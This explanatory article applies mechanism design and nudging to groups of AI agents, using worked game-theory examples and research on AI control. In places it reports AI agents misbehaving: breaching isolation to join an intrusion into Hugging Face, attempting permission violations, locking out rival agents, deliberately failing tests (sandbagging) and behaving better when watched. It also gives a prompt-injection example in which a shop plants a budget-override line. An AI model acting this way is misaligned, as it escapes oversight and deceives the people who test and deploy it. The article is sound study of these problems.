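# Mechanism Design and Nudges for Governing Societies of AI Agents

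## What is a society of AI agents, and how can its collective outcomes be governed?

Mechanism design and nudging are two ways to steer the collective outcomes of many AI agents without changing the agents. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, changes the rules and payments the agents face. Nudging, which comes from behavioural science, changes how their choices are presented.

An AI agent is a system that takes actions toward a goal on behalf of a principal, such as a shopper or a company. It is usually built on a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text. A society of AI agents is a group of many agents that act in one setting and affect one another, often while working for different principals. Its collective outcomes are the results the agents produce together, such as a market price, the division of a budget or an exhausted resource.

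A group of agents can produce a bad outcome even when each agent is only trying to do its job. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents were asked to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents could not coordinate, and they wrote small programs that repeated their requests 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

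Agents that buy and sell are arriving more slowly. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction. Some societies of agents form without anyone planning them. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised channel. They used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up tasks. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the tests worked.

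### Four agents and a common pool

A small game shows how such results come about. Four agents share a pool of tokens, and each takes between 0 and 30 at the same time, without seeing what the others take. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, gave this game to language models. An agent's payoff is the number of tokens it takes times the value of a token. If X is the total taken by all four, each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025X, so every token loses value as the group takes more, much as each extra boat on a fishing ground lowers the catch of all the boats.

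Together the agents earn 2.3X − 0.025X². This total is largest at X = 46, where its slope, 2.3 − 0.05X, is zero. Each agent then takes 11.5 tokens (the experiment used whole numbers, but fractions keep the arithmetic simple). Each token returns 1.15, so the group earns 52.9, or about 13.2 per agent.

A self-interested agent will take more than this. If the other three take 34.5 tokens in total, the fourth does best by taking 28.75. Its payoff then rises from 13.2 to 20.7, while the payoff of each other agent falls from 13.2 to 8.3. Each extra token lowers the value of every token by 0.025, but the agent that takes it bears this loss only on its own tokens.

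More generally, when the others take S in total, an agent's best reply is 46 − S/2. If all four agents reply this way and each takes x, then S = 3x and x = 46 − 1.5x, so x = 18.4. No agent can then gain by changing its own choice alone. Such a set of choices is called a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short.

| | Each agent takes | Total taken (X) | Each token pays | Group earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
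| Best for the group | 11.5 | 46 | 1.15 | 52.9 |
| Equilibrium | 18.4 | 73.6 | 0.46 | 33.9 |
| Collapse | 23 | 92 | 0 | 0 |

When agents act selfishly, the group earns less than two-thirds of what it could have. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do so. The equilibrium is a prediction about agents that pursue their own payoff and calculate correctly, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given language model does either.

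### Four ways to change the result

Someone who wants to lower the total from 73.6 towards 46 can change the agents, their available actions, the payoffs, or how the choice is presented.

Training changes the agents. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, a document that describes the values and behaviour the company intends them to have. A principal's standing instructions also change an agent, though less durably. Under the current rules, four agents that cared only about the group's total would take 46 tokens.

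Prohibition removes actions that agents could otherwise take. With an enforced cap of 11 tokens each, every agent would take 11, and the group would earn 52.8. Online shops already use prohibition. Amazon, for example, blocks outside shopping agents from its site, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

A written rule can change what agents try to do, while enforcement blocks the forbidden action itself. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested both in experiments where an agent had to get work done on a confidential file. The best-paid route led to an outside organisation that could not receive the file without approval or authorised removal of the sensitive content. Agents that read a detailed written rule neither broke it nor tried to in 384 trials. When software checked each action against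 the original permission, agents attempted a violation in 51 trials, and the software stopped every attempt. Enforcement also needs a trustworthy record to check against. Software that relied on a permission label the agents could alter let 22 violations through.

Mechanism design leaves the agents free to take 30 tokens but changes the consequences of doing so. A mechanism is a set of rules specifying what agents may do or report, and what outcome and payments result. (A ban is a mechanism in this broad sense, but it is useful to distinguish rules that block an action from rules that price it.) In the pool game, a fee of about 0.86 per token moves the equilibrium to exactly 46. The fee also collects 39.7 of the 52.9 that the group earns, so the agents are better off only if the designer (whoever sets the rules) returns the money.

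A nudge changes only the choice architecture, which is how options are arranged, worded and displayed. For example, the designer might pre-fill the form with "11" as a default, a value that takes effect unless the agent changes it. The payoffs and the equilibrium of 18.4 stay the same, so an agent that calculated perfectly would ignore the default. Nudges work only when decisions depend on something besides payoffs. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts found that language models do shift toward a default in this game, though how far they shift varies greatly with its wording. With human players, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, found that a low default, chosen for the common good, reduced extraction only temporarily.

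A price increase and a nudge can produce the same outcome. In *Demand response as a common pool resource game*, Buckley told one group of people how much they ought to consume, and raised the price for another group by an amount calculated to produce the first group's consumption. Both groups consumed less than a control group over ten periods, and the group that received the message adjusted sooner.

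### Where a nudge ends

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) takes its test for a nudge from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term in 2008. A nudge must be easy to avoid, and it must not remove options or noticeably change economic incentives. Placing healthy food at eye level is therefore a nudge, but taxing or banning unhealthy food is not. For a game like the one above, the test compares the available actions and their payoffs before and after a change. Removing an action is a prohibition, and materially changing an action's payoff is an incentive. If the actions and payoffs stay the same and an agent can still easily choose otherwise, any resulting shift in behaviour is due to a nudge.

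Prompt injection means planting text in the material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an order. It passes the comparison of lists but is not a nudge. Frey and Ethayarajh distinguish the two by what the text acts on. An injection acts directly on the model, is hard to avoid and often deprives the agent of options it would have had, whereas a nudge acts on the environment and leaves the options in place. A shop is nudging if it lists its own brand first, but injecting if it hides a line telling visiting agents to disregard their budget and buy the brand. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) adds that nudges are ordinary features of digital interfaces, so agents routinely encounter them without any attacker being involved.

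The line between a nudge and a command is less clear for language models than for people, because descriptions and commands both reach the model as text. Under one wording in the pool experiments, the model was told that "the system suggests" a certain number and that it should choose the number it preferred. This appears to be a nudge because all options stay open, but a model trained to obey its system may treat the suggestion as an instruction. The wording is a weaker guide than whether the agent still departs from the suggestion when its principal's goal clearly requires it.

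A tiny fee is harder to classify as a nudge or an incentive. In the pool game, a fee of 0.01 per token lowers the equilibrium take from 18.4 to 18.32 tokens per agent. If agents then cut their take to 12, the cost is too small to explain the drop. They are responding to being told of a fee, so for a single decision the fee functions as a nudge. But a fee of one hundredth of a cent per request would have cost the agents in Anthropic's job queue 240 dollars for their 2.4 million requests, and at that volume it is an incentive. The classification should therefore depend on the total cost over all the decisions an agent makes.

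A displayed reputation score can be a nudge for one agent and an incentive for another. It gives an agent choosing a trading partner new information about each candidate without changing the agent's options or their terms. For the agent being scored, a low score means lost trade, so the display changes how much it can gain by cheating. The score would be a pure nudge only if no agent's later treatment depended on it.

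Whether a default is a nudge depends on how much effort it takes to override. If an agent can replace the pre-filled 11 in the same reply, the default is a nudge. If the override takes ten further calls to a server, the principal incurs computing charges and delay, and the default acts as a fee on every other choice. The effort required can even amount to a ban. Abdullah X's trials ended after six actions, so an agent in a similar setting could not complete an override that took seven.

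### Better rules or better agents?

Most safety testing examines one model at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* noted in September 2024 that evaluations rarely considered interactions between AI systems. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposed shifting alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, from individual models to the whole system of interacting agents.

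*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that agents that share codebases, databases or computing power hold an artificial commons. It argues that this commons has the same problems as human ones, namely free-riding, over-extraction, punishments that set off further punishments, and conflicts that nobody repairs. Since individually aligned agents can still cause harm together, the paper argues that evaluations should cover the "model-in-institution", meaning the model along with the rules it works under.

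The paper concentrates on sanctions because they give rules consequences. It separates the sanction from the arrangements that make it understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and does not call for more punishment. In the pool game, a fine for taking too much is a sanction, and the arrangements around it are a record of who took what, a way to appeal and a way back into the group. The paper proposes tests in repeated dilemmas that vary the model, the task, the kind of resource, the mix of agents, the method of enforcement and the paths to repair. The aim is to sustain beneficial cooperation rather than to maximise cooperation of any kind, which would include sellers working together to keep prices high. The paper offers an argument and a research plan, so the evidence for it has to come from other work.

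The opposite view is that sufficiently well-trained agents would make elaborate rules unnecessary. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) come closest to this view in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, although they regard good mechanisms as necessary and three of them also signed the position paper. Their argument starts from the fact that rules cannot be tailored to every situation. Suppose that each token in the pool pays 1.3 − 0.025X on poor days, and that the agents can tell poor days from good ones but the cap must be the same on both. A cap of 11.5 tokens suits good days but does not bind on poor days, when self-interested agents together earn 10.8 out of a possible 16.9. A cap of 6.5 suits poor days but limits the group to 42.9 out of a possible 52.9 on good days. Agents that wanted the best for the group would take the right amount on both kinds of day without a cap.

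Huang and colleagues prove that under such conditions every available mechanism leaves some welfare unrealised when agents are selfish. The proof relies heavily on the assumption that in some situations no available rule makes the best outcome an equilibrium. This assumption can fail, as in the pool, where the designer can charge each agent, for every token it takes, 0.025 times the number the others took. The equilibrium total is then 46 on good days and 26 on poor ones, which is the best total in each case, and the designer doesn't need to know which kind of day it is. So the theorem matters to the extent that real settings lack such a rule or the means to enforce it. Huang and colleagues consider that the normal case, and they are probably right about open-ended work such as joint software projects, where nobody can measure effort.

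Experiments also support working on the agents themselves. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, Huang and colleagues found that agents told to be selfish reached 39% of the attainable efficiency under enforced contracts, while agents told to maximise the group's total reached 99.5% with no contract at all. This comparison overstates the benefit of prosociality, since the second instruction nearly gives away the answer, and four of the five models behaved almost selfishly without it. Anthropic's results are stronger evidence because nobody told the agents to get along. Three copies of a model were each told to convert the same program into a different language, and none knew at first about the others. With two older models, most of the 120 runs ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some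 of these an agent had first won by force.

Those agents were copies of one model from one company. A marketplace or a shared server has to admit agents that its operator did not train, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defector can cause collapse. Even without a collapse, a defector can gain at the expense of well-meaning agents. If one selfish agent shares the pool with three that care only about the group's total payoff, the selfish agent takes its maximum of 30, and the others cut back to a combined 16 to keep the total taken at 46. The defector then receives 34.5 of the group's payoff of 52.9.

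An experiment can distinguish between the two views by changing one rule while keeping the same agents, then changing the agents while keeping the same rule. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) did both in 33,924 games with seven models. Three agents had to contribute enough resources to reach a common target, and the rule being tested decided who was eliminated if they fell short. Changing only that rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. The safest rule also depended on the model. Eliminating the richest agent was safest for Gemini 3 Pro, while eliminating nobody until the last round was safest for the other six.

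In Chen's data, the gap between the best and worst rules grew from 42 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 58 for its successor, Claude Haiku 4.5. We would expect the gap to shrink as models improve if training were going to make rules unimportant, but two models cannot establish a trend, and both are now well behind the leading ones. A much better test would repeat the comparison with current models and with groups that mix agents from several developers.

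## How can rules lead self-interested agents to a chosen outcome?

A mechanism designer first chooses an outcome, such as 46 tokens taken from the pool, and then looks for rules under which self-interested agents will produce it. Economists usually work in the opposite direction, taking a set of rules and predicting what people will do under them.

The field began with the economist Leonid Hurwicz. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), he defined a mechanism in 1960 as a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. A message can be a bid, a vote or a number of tokens to take, and the outcome can include payments. The best outcome usually depends on each agent's private information, called its type, such as how much its principal values a computing slot. But the designer sees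 only the messages, which agents choose to serve their own interests.

Hurwicz added the idea of incentive compatibility in 1972. Economists now call a mechanism incentive compatible if honest reporting is each agent's best choice when the others are honest too. A mechanism is strategy-proof if honest reporting is a best choice whatever the others do. Strategy-proofness is stronger because an agent doesn't need to predict what the others will do.

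### A fee for the common pool

The pool game is an easy case because nothing in it is private. If the designer charges a fee f for each token, an agent that takes x tokens while the others take S earns x(2.3 − 0.025(x + S)) − fx. The agent stops when one more token would add nothing to its payoff, which is when 2.3 − f − 0.05x − 0.025S = 0. If all four agents take x, then S = 3x, so 2.3 − f = 0.125x. The designer wants x = 11.5, so the fee must be 2.3 − 1.4375 = 0.8625.

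This is also the harm that taking one more token does to the other three agents, which together hold 34.5 tokens at the best outcome and lose 0.025 on each token. The fee makes the agent that takes the extra token pay for that harm.

The way the designer returns the 39.7 it collects also matters. The Academy warns that sharing out surplus revenue can destroy the incentives that a payment creates. In the pool, if each agent gets back a quarter of all the fees, it recovers a quarter of its own, so its effective fee is only 0.647 and it takes 13.2 tokens. The designer can avoid this by giving each agent a third of what the other three paid, so that no agent can change its own refund. In equilibrium, the refunds are equal.

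| | Each agent takes | Group earns from the pool | Each agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 18.4 | 33.9 | 8.5 |
| Fee of 0.8625, designer keeps the money | 11.5 | 52.9 | 3.3 |
| Same fee, each agent gets a quarter of all fees | 13.2 | 51.7 | 12.9 |
| Same fee, each agent gets a third of the others' fees | 11.5 | 52.9 | 13.2 |

To set the fee, the designer needs to know the value of the first token and the number of agents. If the first token is worth a and there are n agents, the same steps give a fee of a(n − 1)/(2n). The slope of 0.025 cancels out, so the designer doesn't need to know it if the value falls in a straight line and the agents are alike. The designer must also be able to count what each agent takes. If the designer has the wrong starting value, the fee will be wrong too. On the poor days of the previous section, when the first token is worth 1.3, a fee of 0.8625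 cuts the total to 14 tokens when 26 would be best. The group then earns 13.3 out of a possible 16.9, which is still more than the 10.8 it would earn with no fee.

The other charge from the previous section, which for each token is 0.025 times the number the others took, depends on the slope but not on the starting value. Its weakness is that it fixes only the total, so every split that adds up to 46 is an equilibrium. In one such split, a single agent takes 30 tokens and earns 22.5 after the charge, while each of the others takes about 5.3 and earns 0.7.

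### The second-price auction

A designer that does not know the starting value could ask the agents, but if it keeps the fees, every agent gains when the fee is set too low and so has a reason to understate the value. Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, described the same problem for a state agency that tries to set a fair market price. The agency must learn about supply and demand from buyers and sellers who can move the price in their favour by misreporting. He proposed choosing the payments so that no trader gains from a false report.

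The second-price auction is the simplest example. Agents submit sealed bids for one item, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If an agent values the item at v and the highest bid among the others is p, the agent gains v − p by winning and nothing by losing, and it cannot change p.

1. If p is below v, the agent wants to win. A bid of v wins and earns v − p. Any other winning bid earns exactly the same, and a bid below p throws the gain away.
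2. If p is above v, the agent wants to lose, and a bid of v loses. Only a bid of p or more could change that, and the agent would then pay more than the item is worth to it.
3. If p equals v, the agent earns nothing whether it wins or loses.

Bidding v is therefore a best choice in every case, so the auction is strategy-proof. The agent's bid determines whether it wins but does not affect the price it pays if it wins.

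An ordinary sealed-bid auction, where the winner pays its own bid, does not have this property. Vickrey found that in equilibrium, N bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 each bid (N − 1)/N of their value. An agent with a value of 0.8 bids 0.4 against one rival and 0.72 against nine, so it has to know how many rivals it has and what they are likely to bid. Vickrey considered it a major advantage of the second-price rule that bidders need to think only about what the item is worth to them.

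### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea in the early 1970s from auctions to collective choices in general. The resulting Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism applies when an agent's payoff is the value it puts on the outcome minus what it pays, an assumption that economists call quasi-linear utility. Each agent reports its value for every possible outcome. The designer chooses the outcome x* with the largest total reported value and charges agent i

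tᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*)

The first term is the most the other agents could have had if agent i had not taken part, and the second is what they have now. Agent i pays the difference, which is the loss its presence causes the others.

Suppose a server has two identical computing slots, and three agents value a slot at 9, 7 and 4. Each agent can use only one slot. The total value is largest when the first two agents get the slots.

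| Agent's value | Others' total without it | Others' total with it | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 9 + 4 = 13 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 + 7 = 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Each winner pays 4 because it keeps the third agent from getting a slot worth 4. Vickrey had already found this pattern for any number m of identical items, where the top m bidders each get one and pay the (m + 1)st highest value.

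Honesty is a best choice here, as in every VCG mechanism. Agent i's payoff is its own value for the chosen outcome, plus the others' reported values for it, minus a term that agent i cannot influence. The designer picks the outcome that maximises the sum of all reported values. If agent i reports truthfully, that outcome also maximises its own payoff, so a false report cannot increase it.

However, the payments rarely match what the designer needs to collect. Suppose three agents could share a tool that costs 12 and is worth 6, 5 and 4 to them. The tool is worth buying because these values add up to 15. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives a version of the mechanism for such projects in which each agent pays the cost minus the total value the others report. The agents would pay 3, 2 and 1, which covers only half of the cost.

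The slot auction has the opposite problem, a surplus of 8, and returning it to the agents gives them a reason to misreport. If the three agents split the revenue equally, the losing agent can report 6.9 instead of 4. The winners then pay 6.9 each, and the loser's share rises from 2.7 to 4.6. Funding each agent's refund only from the others' payments worked in the pool, but it fails here because the loser's report sets the price the others pay.

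### The revelation principle

Direct mechanisms ask agents only to report their types. The revelation principle shows that more complex mechanisms, with many rounds of offers, threats and bluffs, can't achieve anything more in equilibrium. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, some direct mechanism has an honest equilibrium with the same outcomes.

The proof constructs the direct mechanism by adding a program that plays each agent's equilibrium strategy on its behalf. In the ordinary auction with two bidders, for example, each bids half its value in equilibrium. With the program added, each bidder reports its value to the program, which halves it and submits the result as a bid. A bidder with a value of 0.8 that reports 0.8 still bids 0.4. If it could gain by reporting 0.6, it could also have gained by bidding 0.3 in the original auction, and then 0.4 would not have been its equilibrium bid.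 The same argument applies to any mechanism.

In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) describes a more general version that also covers hidden actions, such as effort nobody can observe. A trustworthy mediator collects confidential reports and privately recommends an action to each agent. The mediator's plan is incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for all agents to report honestly and follow their recommendations. A designer can then write these requirements as inequalities and search among the plans that satisfy them, without considering every possible institution.

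Conitzer and Walsh note in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that critics object to the principle's assumption that agents have unlimited computing power. In some settings, a mechanism that gives agents an incentive to lie does as well as any honest one, and does strictly better when agents cannot work out their best lie. The principle also guarantees only that an honest equilibrium exists. Worse equilibria may exist alongside it, much as the second charge in the pool allowed very unequal divisions.

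Maskin worked on that second problem, asking when a designer can make the equilibrium outcomes exactly match the desirable ones. For agents that know one another's preferences, his answer depends on a condition called monotonicity. It requires a desirable outcome to stay desirable when preferences change, as long as no agent starts ranking it below an alternative it had matched or beaten in that agent's ranking. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) states the theorem that no mechanism can implement a goal that violates monotonicity. With three or more agents, any goal has a mechanism that implements it if the goal satisfies monotonicity and never lets a single agent veto what all the others rank first.

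### Two impossibility theorems

Voting is the natural tool when agents must agree on one thing, such as a data format, without exchanging money. In an example from Conitzer and Walsh, three voters choose among a, b and c. The option with the most first-place votes wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. The first voter backs a and the second backs b. The third prefers c to b and b to a. If it votes honestly for c, the three-way tie goes to a, its worst option, so it does better by voting for b, which then wins.

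A better voting rule does not remove the problem. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that do not use chance, pick exactly one winner, allow voters any ranking of the options, and have at least three possible winners. Such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter always gets its favourite. Gibbard (1973) proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite published a proof in 1975.

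A separate theorem covers trade, and Myerson uses an example to show the problem behind it, which is that a trader can gain by misreporting its value. An object is worth either 0 or 80 to its seller and either 20 or 100 to a buyer, with equal chances, and each side knows only its own value. A mediator asks both sides for their values and recommends a sale at the midpoint whenever the buyer's is higher. A seller with a value of 0 that answers honestly gets 10 or 50, for an average of 30. If it claims 80, it sells only when the buyer's value is 100, but the price is 90 and its average rises to 45, so it lies.

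The mediator can restore honesty only by making lying less profitable. In the best plan that treats both sides alike, a seller that values the item at 0 and a buyer that values it at 100 always trade at 50. If only one side is eager to trade, the sale goes ahead with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the reluctant side with no gain. The eager seller then expects to earn 33.3 whether it lies or not. However, the mediator must sometimes block a sale that would benefit the pair, which lowers their combined average earnings from 35 to 33.3.

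Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that such losses are unavoidable under broad conditions. One seller and one buyer bargain over a single indivisible object. Each is risk-neutral and has quasi-linear utility. Their values are independent, each can fall anywhere in a known interval with positive probability density, and the two intervals overlap. Then no mechanism can do all of the following without outside money:

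- make honest reporting an equilibrium;
- give each side a non-negative expected gain once it knows its own value;
- produce a trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, perfectly efficient trade requires an outside subsidy of at least 1/6. That equals the entire expected gain from trade, so paying it would make no sense. Without a subsidy, the best mechanism produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which preserves 84% of the possible gain.

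The assumptions matter. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, each equally likely, a fixed price of 2 meets all three requirements, because neither trader can have a value in between. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption of quasi-linear utility and found that efficient trade becomes possible if, among other conditions, the traders' utilities do not respond too strongly to their private information.

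### How designers live with the limits

Payments are one way to avoid the voting theorem's conclusion. The VCG mechanism can be strategy-proof without a dictator because it doesn't have to work for every possible ranking. It only has to work for agents who would rather pay less for the same outcome and whom money can compensate for a worse one.

Where payments are unavailable, designers look for settings in which preferences have a simple shape, such as single-peaked preferences, where each agent likes an outcome less the further it lies from its ideal in either direction. Suppose three agents with such preferences must agree on a cap, and their ideal caps are 8, 12 and 20. If the rule picks the median report, the cap is 12, and the agent that wants 20 gains nothing by reporting 30 because the median stays at 12. If the rule takes the average, the same exaggeration raises the cap from 13.3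 to 16.7.

A related rule, the uniform rule, divides a scarce resource by giving every agent its request up to a common limit, set so that the whole supply is used. Suppose three agents want 5, 12 and 20 hours of computing time and only 30 hours are available. The limit is then 13, and the agents get 5, 12 and 13 hours. The third agent cannot get more by asking for more. If the hours were divided in proportion to requests, it would get 16.2 hours by asking for 20, but could get the full 20 by asking for 34. Novikov reports that for single-peaked preferences the uniform rule is the only one that is strategy-proof, wastes nothing and treats all agents alike.

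Randomising the voting rule helps less. As Conitzer and Walsh explain, Gibbard later showed that every strategy-proof random rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on at most one voter's ballot or lets only two options win. Under some voting rules, a successful lie is hard to compute in the worst case. Some researchers have hoped this difficulty would stop voters from lying, but worst cases may be rare. Friedgut, Keller and colleagues proved that with three options, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to a choice between two options. Computational difficulty is therefore a weak defence against an agent that can simulate thousands of lies before it votes.

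In trade, designers usually settle for an approximate goal. A fixed price is strategy-proof because each side can only accept or refuse it. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. It often does better. When the cost and the value are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, a price of 0.5 captures 75% of the gains, compared with 84% for the best mechanism.

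The number of participants also matters, with larger groups making markets more efficient but joint projects harder to fund. In a double auction, where buyers and sellers all post prices, the outcome approaches full efficiency as more traders join. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a result by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite that when a shared project needs everyone's consent, the probability that the group funds it falls towards zero as the group grows. A society of a thousand agents could therefore run an efficient market for computing time and still fail to pay for a shared security tool that would benefit them all. Compulsory contributions can solve that problem, but some agents would then prefer not to take part.

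### What the theory takes for granted

The proofs above assume that each participant makes its own decisions. In the slot auction, the agent that values a slot at 4 sets the price for the other two. If the other two pay that agent to report 0, the price falls to 0 and the three can divide the 8 saved. Vickrey noted that his result holds only if bidders do not collude. An agent that bids under several names also violates the assumption, because several participants are then controlled by one decision-maker.

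Each agent must also have stable preferences. An agent that values a slot at 7 under one wording of its task and at 3 under another has no single true value to report, so strategy-proofness guarantees nothing. Some mechanisms allow preferences to change over time, including a version of VCG that charges each agent in every period for the harm its presence causes. But these mechanisms still assume that the agent's preferences in each period are fixed before the designer asks about them.

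Many mechanisms also depend on correct beliefs. Myerson's trading plan keeps the eager seller honest only if the seller believes the probability that the buyer is eager is at most one half. At a believed probability of 0.7, the seller expects 40 from honesty and 46.7 from lying. Strategy-proof mechanisms avoid this weakness, which is a strong reason to prefer them when the designer cannot know what the agents believe.

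Even then, agents have to recognise their best strategy. Novikov describes a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness, which requires the worst result of following the honest strategy to be at least as good as the best result of departing from it. An auction with openly rising bids meets this standard, but a sealed second-price auction does not.

Finally, the designer must follow its own rules. A seller that sees the bids of 9, 7 and 4 could invent a fourth bid of 6.9 and collect 13.8 instead of 8. Vickrey foresaw this and suggested that a trustworthy third party hold and certify the bids. Novikov reports a theorem by Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li that a revenue-maximising auction cannot combine a single round of bids, strategy-proofness and a seller with no profitable way to cheat undetected. A seller whom nobody can check therefore has to give up either strategy-proofness, by making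 winners pay their own bids, or the single round, by letting the price rise in the open.

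## What changes when the designer knows neither the agents' aims nor their abilities?

In the slot auction, the designer did not know how much each agent valued a slot, but it knew that every agent wanted one and preferred to pay less, and it handed out the slots itself. The designer of rules for AI agents often knows less and controls less. It may not know what an agent is trying to achieve, what it can do or what it has found out, and the agent chooses its own actions once the rules are in place.

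Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, extended the theory to this case. In their model, an agent's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can take, and its information, which covers both its beliefs about the world and the quality of the signals it will receive. Events run in a fixed order:

1. The agent, which knows its type, sends a report.
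2. The mechanism recommends a plan, which gives an action for each signal the agent might receive, and sets a reward for each action.
3. The agent receives its private signal.
4. The agent takes any action it is capable of, recommended or not, and collects the reward.

An infinitely negative reward amounts to a ban, so the model covers permissions as well as payments.

Bergemann and colleagues count as reports not only an agent's statements but also its test scores, the proposed actions it submits for approval, its record in a trial period and its behaviour during training. An agent therefore misreports when it fails a test on purpose, or when it behaves better in training than it will afterwards. Misreporting doesn't require a plan. If developers retrain the models they catch misbehaving and keep the rest, they select for models that misbehave only when nobody is watching.

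### Honesty and obedience

In the model, an agent can hide an ability by deliberately failing a test, but it can't fake an ability it lacks. It can therefore claim to be another type only if it can pass every test that the other type can. Agents can fake preferences, however, because a biased agent can say whatever an unbiased one would.

Myerson's version of the revelation principle, which covers both honest reports and obedience to recommendations, still holds, but its proof must also show that every lie available to an agent in the direct mechanism was available to it in the original one. This is true because a more able agent can send every message that a less able agent can.

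The mechanism must also deter a lie followed by disobedience, even when neither pays by itself. Suppose that some agents in the pool game can take up to 30 tokens and others only 10, and that the designer asks each agent for its limit. It caps agents that report 30 at 11.5 tokens. It tells agents that report 10 to take 10 and sets no cap, since they could not take more anyway. If the other three agents take 34.5 tokens in total, an agent that can take 30 has these choices:

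| Report | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| "30" | Takes 11.5, as told | 13.2 |
| "10" | Takes 10, as told | 11.9 |
| "10" | Takes 28.75 | 20.7 |

An agent that lies and then obeys ends up worse off, and the cap prevents an agent that reports honestly from disobeying. But an agent that lies and then disobeys gains 7.5. The designer can prevent this by enforcing a cap of 10 on every agent that reports 10, which has no downside when the report is true. In general, the designer can ban every action outside the plan for the reported type.

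Bans cannot enforce every plan, because a plan may require different actions after different signals. Consider a trading agent that learns whether demand is high or low. It prefers buying to selling by 3 when demand is high and by 1 when demand is low. The designer wants it to sell when demand is high and buy when demand is low, but cannot observe demand. The agent will sell when demand is high only if selling earns an extra reward of at least 3, and it will keep buying when demand is low only if that reward is at most 1, so no single reward works. A designer that could observe demand would reward selling only when demand was high.

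Bergemann and colleagues turn this into a general test, which takes a cycle of signals and gives each signal the action that the plan assigns to the next. If these swaps would raise the agent's total payoff in any cycle, no rewards can support the plan, because the differences in reward cancel out around the cycle. A similar test on cycles of types shows whether rewards can also keep the reports honest. A computer can check a given plan quickly, but finding the best plan is harder. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly notes that the revelation principle does not guarantee that the honest mechanism is simple, fast or even computable.

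### When is it worth testing for ability?

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. Bergemann and colleagues study it in a model where the state of the world is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A human wants the agent's action to match the state, and the loss is the square of the error. The agent can see the state but aims too high by a fixed amount, its bias. An agent of ability c cannot take an action above c. The human cannot see the state, but can test the agent and then cap its actions.

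If the human knew that an agent had a bias b of at most one half, the best cap would be 1 − b. A tighter cap would stop the agent from responding to high states, and a looser one would let it act on its bias more often. A more biased agent should therefore get a tighter cap. Whether the human can apply this rule depends on how bias and ability are related, as an example with two kinds of agent shows.

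| | Agent of ability 0.8 | Agent of ability 1 | Do these caps work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler agent is less biased | Bias 0.3, cap 0.7 | Bias 0.1, cap 0.9 | Yes |
| Abler agent is more biased | Bias 0.1, cap 0.9 | Bias 0.3, cap 0.7 | No |

In the first case, the less able agent wants the looser cap but cannot pass the test for it, and the abler agent has no reason to fail. The test therefore screens out the more biased agent, and the human does as well as if both types were known. In the second case, the abler agent gets the looser cap by failing the test on purpose. Testing therefore doesn't help, and the human can do no better than to give everyone the same cap, which is about 0.78 if the two kinds of agent are equally common.

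Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. When bias rises over part of the range and falls over the rest, the best policy is a mixture in which agents of moderate ability share one cap and those that demonstrate very high ability get more freedom.

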